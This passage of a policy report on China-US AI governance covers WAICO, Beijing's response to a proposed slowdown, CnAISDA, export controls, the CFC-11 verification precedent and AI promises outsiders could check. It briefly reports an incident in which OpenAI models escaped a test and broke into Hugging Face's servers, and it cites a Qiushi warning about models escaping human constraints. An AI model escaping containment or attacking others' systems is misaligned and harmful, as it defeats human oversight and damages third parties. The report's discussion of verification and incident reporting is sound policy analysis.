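China has followed through most on its own proposals. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement on July 16, 2026. The reported members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan, but no major Western democracy. Xi promised 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries.

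WAICO's early program focuses on training and access to AI, not the safety of frontier models. Many governments want that focus. According to Asia Society, governments at a United Nations meeting on AI governance in Geneva earlier that month ranked building their own capacity first, while most non-government groups ranked safety first.

Foreign analysts disagree about whether WAICO competes with the UN. Alvin Wang Graylin, who wrote Asia Society's account, thinks China intends it as a rival venue for setting standards, but that its work would complement a fund the UN has proposed for poorer countries. He recommends that Western governments take part as observers. Xue Lan, the State Council adviser, wrote in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇* (2026) that global AI governance had moved during the year from forming a consensus to building institutions. WAICO is one such institution, but training foreign officials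 does not show whether Chinese models are safe.

### Why Beijing rejected a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, as Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reported.

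Beijing's stated position is that AI should develop openly for everyone's benefit and that countries should govern it together, preferably through the UN. In June, spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI "should not be owned by major countries" (Global Times, 2026, *AI should not be owned by major countries*). Gao Wen, who runs Pengcheng Lab and advises the government on AI strategy, was blunter, telling a Hong Kong forum on December 2 that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He thought regulation should make systems trustworthy instead of holding back the technology.

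The official answer had become less hostile by December 8. When a reporter asked whether China would agree to a coordinated slowdown, Mao didn't say yes or no, but called for better measures against loss of control and for talks at the UN, as 张 (2026) reported in *中方是否同意协同放缓AI发展步伐？*. According to the reporter, Amodei opposed pausing without a global agreement that included China. Each side can therefore cite the other as its reason for not slowing down.

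Outside observers offer several other explanations for Beijing's refusal. A slowdown could preserve America's lead. Trump had told Fox News in May that the United States was "leading China by a lot" and was going to win, which made it easy to suspect the motives behind an American request to slow down. Chinese developers would also be slowing down while American export controls denied them the best chips.

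Distrust is another obstacle. People Graylin met in Shanghai were willing to cooperate but doubted that Washington would keep its side of an agreement. They complained mainly about export controls and American blacklists of Chinese companies. They had some grounds for doubt, because the Geneva talks didn't continue under the next American president.

Chinese leaders may also fear different things. The day after Amodei's call, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on the dangers of AI. The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party* (2026) reports that he saw an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power. That is a safety concern in the broad sense of *anquan*, but slowing American laboratories would do little to reduce it. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) describes a long history of Chinese governments treating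 science as a main means of development and state-building. Officials raised on that view would find a deliberate slowdown strange.

These explanations differ in what they imply about safety. A government that feared loss of control as much as Amodei does might still reject his proposal if it expected to be cheated or left permanently behind. Gao's remarks fit the crowding-out account, but the refusal as a whole is weak evidence for it. The American proposal also came from company chiefs, who could not offer Beijing anything in return, such as chips.

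### An intelligence explosion in *Qiushi*

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. The term usually means that AI improves itself so fast that people can't keep up, although some Chinese readers take the phrase, 智能爆发, to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

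According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others may read it as the journal's view rather than a change in policy.

Some evidence supports Sheehan. In July, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), a comment on *Qiushi*'s website, had been more cautious. It discussed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. It quoted Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20 percent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks such fears are exaggerated, and concluded that a growing number of people see the risk as real. By November the journal was presenting the warning as its own view. The website published the passage again on November 27, in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which suggests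 that nobody had judged it a mistake.

But the warning is one sentence in a long essay, and the second publication was an extract that advertised the first. The essay's proposals are useful but much milder than its warning of a threat to human survival. It suggests that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust from there. It doesn't call for a slowdown.

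The essay is good evidence that Chinese officials and scholars can now discuss extinction risk without embarrassment, but weaker evidence that the leadership has decided to act on it. The same language in a speech by Xi or an instruction to a ministry would be stronger evidence of such a decision.

### A network on one side, an agency on the other

If China's government decided to cooperate with other countries on AI risk, it might do so through the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network launched in 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad and that it also advises the government. It has no power over developers and does not test models itself, although some members, such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory, run their own tests.

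A network lets Beijing bring the best-known experts together without choosing one institution over the others, and talk to foreign institutes outside the UN without imposing new rules on Chinese companies. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. One of its members is a research center under the industry ministry with little record in AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to speak for development. The association's leaders credibly say that the government supports them, but their exact relationship with it is unclear. A foreign institute therefore can't be sure whether a promise from CnAISDA commits anyone else.

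The ministries have more power, but it is split among them. The Foreign Ministry represents China in AI talks, while the internet regulator, the industry and planning ministries, the security services and the army each control something that an agreement might need. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the Foreign Ministry lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the others. A Chinese diplomat could promise to report dangerous incidents but be unable to make a laboratory or the army hand over the information.

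Washington has much the same problem:

| Task | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Test frontier models | Several institutes, mostly without authority over developers | CAISI, by voluntary agreement; nuclear laboratories for weapons risks |
| Control a release | Internet regulator, for public services | No agency with a general power of approval |
| Lead talks | Foreign Ministry, with other ministries | Treasury in 2026; White House and State Department in 2024 |
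| Judge military and intelligence risks | Army and security services | National Security Agency and the military |

CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other civilian American agency, but its standing is insecure. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in the job. In June, officials reportedly told the center to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order. That order asks developers to voluntarily give the government early access to powerful models. Asia Society says American officials, including CAISI's, have not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers at international meetings.

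The American side has one clear advantage because CAISI is a government agency with regular access to leading developers. China has an advantage in continuity, since Xi is likely to deal with several American administrations. An incident channel needs a person on each side who understands the problem and can order somebody to fix it, and neither advantage provides that.

### Self-reliance and export controls

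Beijing's drive for self-reliance, which American export controls have strengthened, makes cooperation harder. The Chinese and American governments now each treat some knowledge that safety researchers want to share as a strategic asset.

The controls also affect who can attend a meeting. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a CnAISDA member that tests models, is on an American trade blacklist, which Asia Society says would make it an awkward partner for American officials. Chinese contacts told Graylin that taking some companies off such lists would be the best sign of goodwill. He agrees that this could be worth trying with a few less sensitive firms, because Washington could reverse the decision. Skeptics reply that removing them would give Chinese companies real benefits in return for vague promises.

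China may soon restrict its own exports too. According to Asia Society, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported in July 2026 that Chinese authorities were considering tighter controls on advanced AI models and chip technology. Officials had already met large technology firms about limiting foreign access to their most capable models, including unreleased ones. Yet the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that nobody was pressing them to stop releasing model weights. They may not have known of the plan, officials may have disagreed about it, or the controls may have been narrower than a ban on releasing weights.

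Washington has gone further at least once, in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreign nationals from access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model. Both governments can give good security reasons for such controls, especially for models that are good at hacking. But strict Chinese controls would end the outside testing that open weights now allow.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favors exchanging incident reports and methods for testing models, but she says China would not accept "being folded passively" into checks that the United States had designed alone. A workable system of checks would have to apply equally to OpenAI and DeepSeek.

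### How scientists caught illegal CFC-11

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, provides a good example of checks that did not depend on a government's own figures. It required countries to end production of CFC-11, an ozone-damaging gas once used to make insulating foam, for nearly all uses by 2010. Governments report their own production, and the treaty has no inspectors to send to factories.

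Scientists can check the total because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere. Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys roughly 2 percent of it each year. If the air holds 5 million tonnes and nobody releases any more, it should lose about 100,000 tonnes in a year. If measurements show a fall of only 50,000 tonnes, somebody must have released about 50,000.

Some emissions were normal, because old foam and refrigerators leak. Stephen Montzka and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2018, estimated global emissions at about 54,000 tonnes a year between 2002 and 2012. Emissions then rose by about 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, when they should have declined slowly as the old foam ran out. Leaks from old products could hardly explain the increase, which pointed to new production.

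Global measurements couldn't show where the CFC-11 came from. In 2019, Matt Rigby and colleagues traced it using readings from two islands, Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. The readings jumped when the wind blew from a place that was releasing the gas, and the researchers used weather models to find where that air had come from. They found that eastern China had released about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

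That accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The rest may have come from elsewhere in China or from other countries, but much of the world had no station close enough to detect it.

Further evidence came from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, which reported in 2018 that 18 Chinese foam companies in ten provinces had admitted to using the gas, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Chinese authorities inspected factories, closed illegal producers and expanded their own monitoring. They reported finding too few violators to explain the emissions, but the emissions still fell. Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2021) estimated that eastern China released about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, about 10,000 tonnes less than its annual average for 2014–2017.

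The correction was incomplete. Park and colleagues estimated that eastern China could still hold up to 112,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11, probably in new foam that will leak for decades. The problem also took years to detect under the treaty. Emissions began to rise in about 2013, and the first paper appeared in 2018.

The case is encouraging because the Chinese government acted once outsiders had published evidence that it couldn't easily dismiss. But acting was politically easy. The culprits were mostly small foam and chemical businesses, and there was no sign that Beijing had ordered them to cheat, so it could punish them without giving up anything it wanted. A dangerous model at a national champion would be a harder test of Beijing's willingness to act, as one at OpenAI would be for Washington.

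### AI promises that outsiders could check

AI has nothing like a gas that drifts to a Korean island. A developer can train a dangerous model inside a building and leave no trace that reveals what the model can do. But outsiders could check some promises without relying on reported figures:

| Promise | What outsiders could check | What they would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety tests before release | Whether the document exists, and its date | Tests the developer left out |
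| Release open-weight models only with certain safeguards | The model itself, by downloading and testing it | Stronger models kept inside the company |
| Answer an incident hotline | Practice calls at unexpected times | Incidents that nobody reports |
| Limit the size of data centers | Satellite images, power lines and cooling equipment | What the computers are doing |
| Pause training above a certain size | Very little without access to chips or records | Most violations |
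| Keep humans in control of nuclear weapons | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |

The first three are the most practical place to start because neither country would have to admit inspectors and both countries could begin at once. They would apply equally to American companies, which would test whether Washington was serious. A broken promise to publish tests would be obvious on the day of release.

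Reports of attacks like the Hugging Face incident might take the place of air measurements. The models attacked another organization's computers, so people outside OpenAI had evidence of a break-in. Victims, cloud companies and security researchers could report such attacks to a shared international database, whichever country the model came from.

A common vocabulary would make these reports more useful. The *Qiushi* essay says that differences between countries' rules for reporting software flaws delayed repairs in 2026, when faults in widely used open-source models harmed companies in dozens of countries. In Shanghai, Graylin heard a proposal for shared definitions of incidents and thresholds for deciding which are urgent. Its supporters cited the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies set rules for avoiding collisions while remaining enemies. Xiao Qian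 of Tsinghua also suggests that the Chinese and American governments practice responding to an AI accident together, partly because one might mistake a malfunction for an attack.

Amodei's proposal depends most on a promise to pause training, which is also the hardest promise to verify. Satellite images can reveal a large data center, but not whether it is training a frontier model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the chips or to records of their use, and both governments would worry that inspections could be used for spying.

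China's AI training may be easier to check now than it will be later. Graylin found that China's frontier training still relies largely on advanced foreign chips in data centers abroad, where the host country or the chips' owner could in principle count them and ask how customers use them. If China makes enough good chips at home, that opportunity will shrink. The United States trains its leading models mostly on its own territory, so under a system that relied on foreign hosts, China would be monitored far more closely than the United States, and Beijing would have good reason to refuse it.
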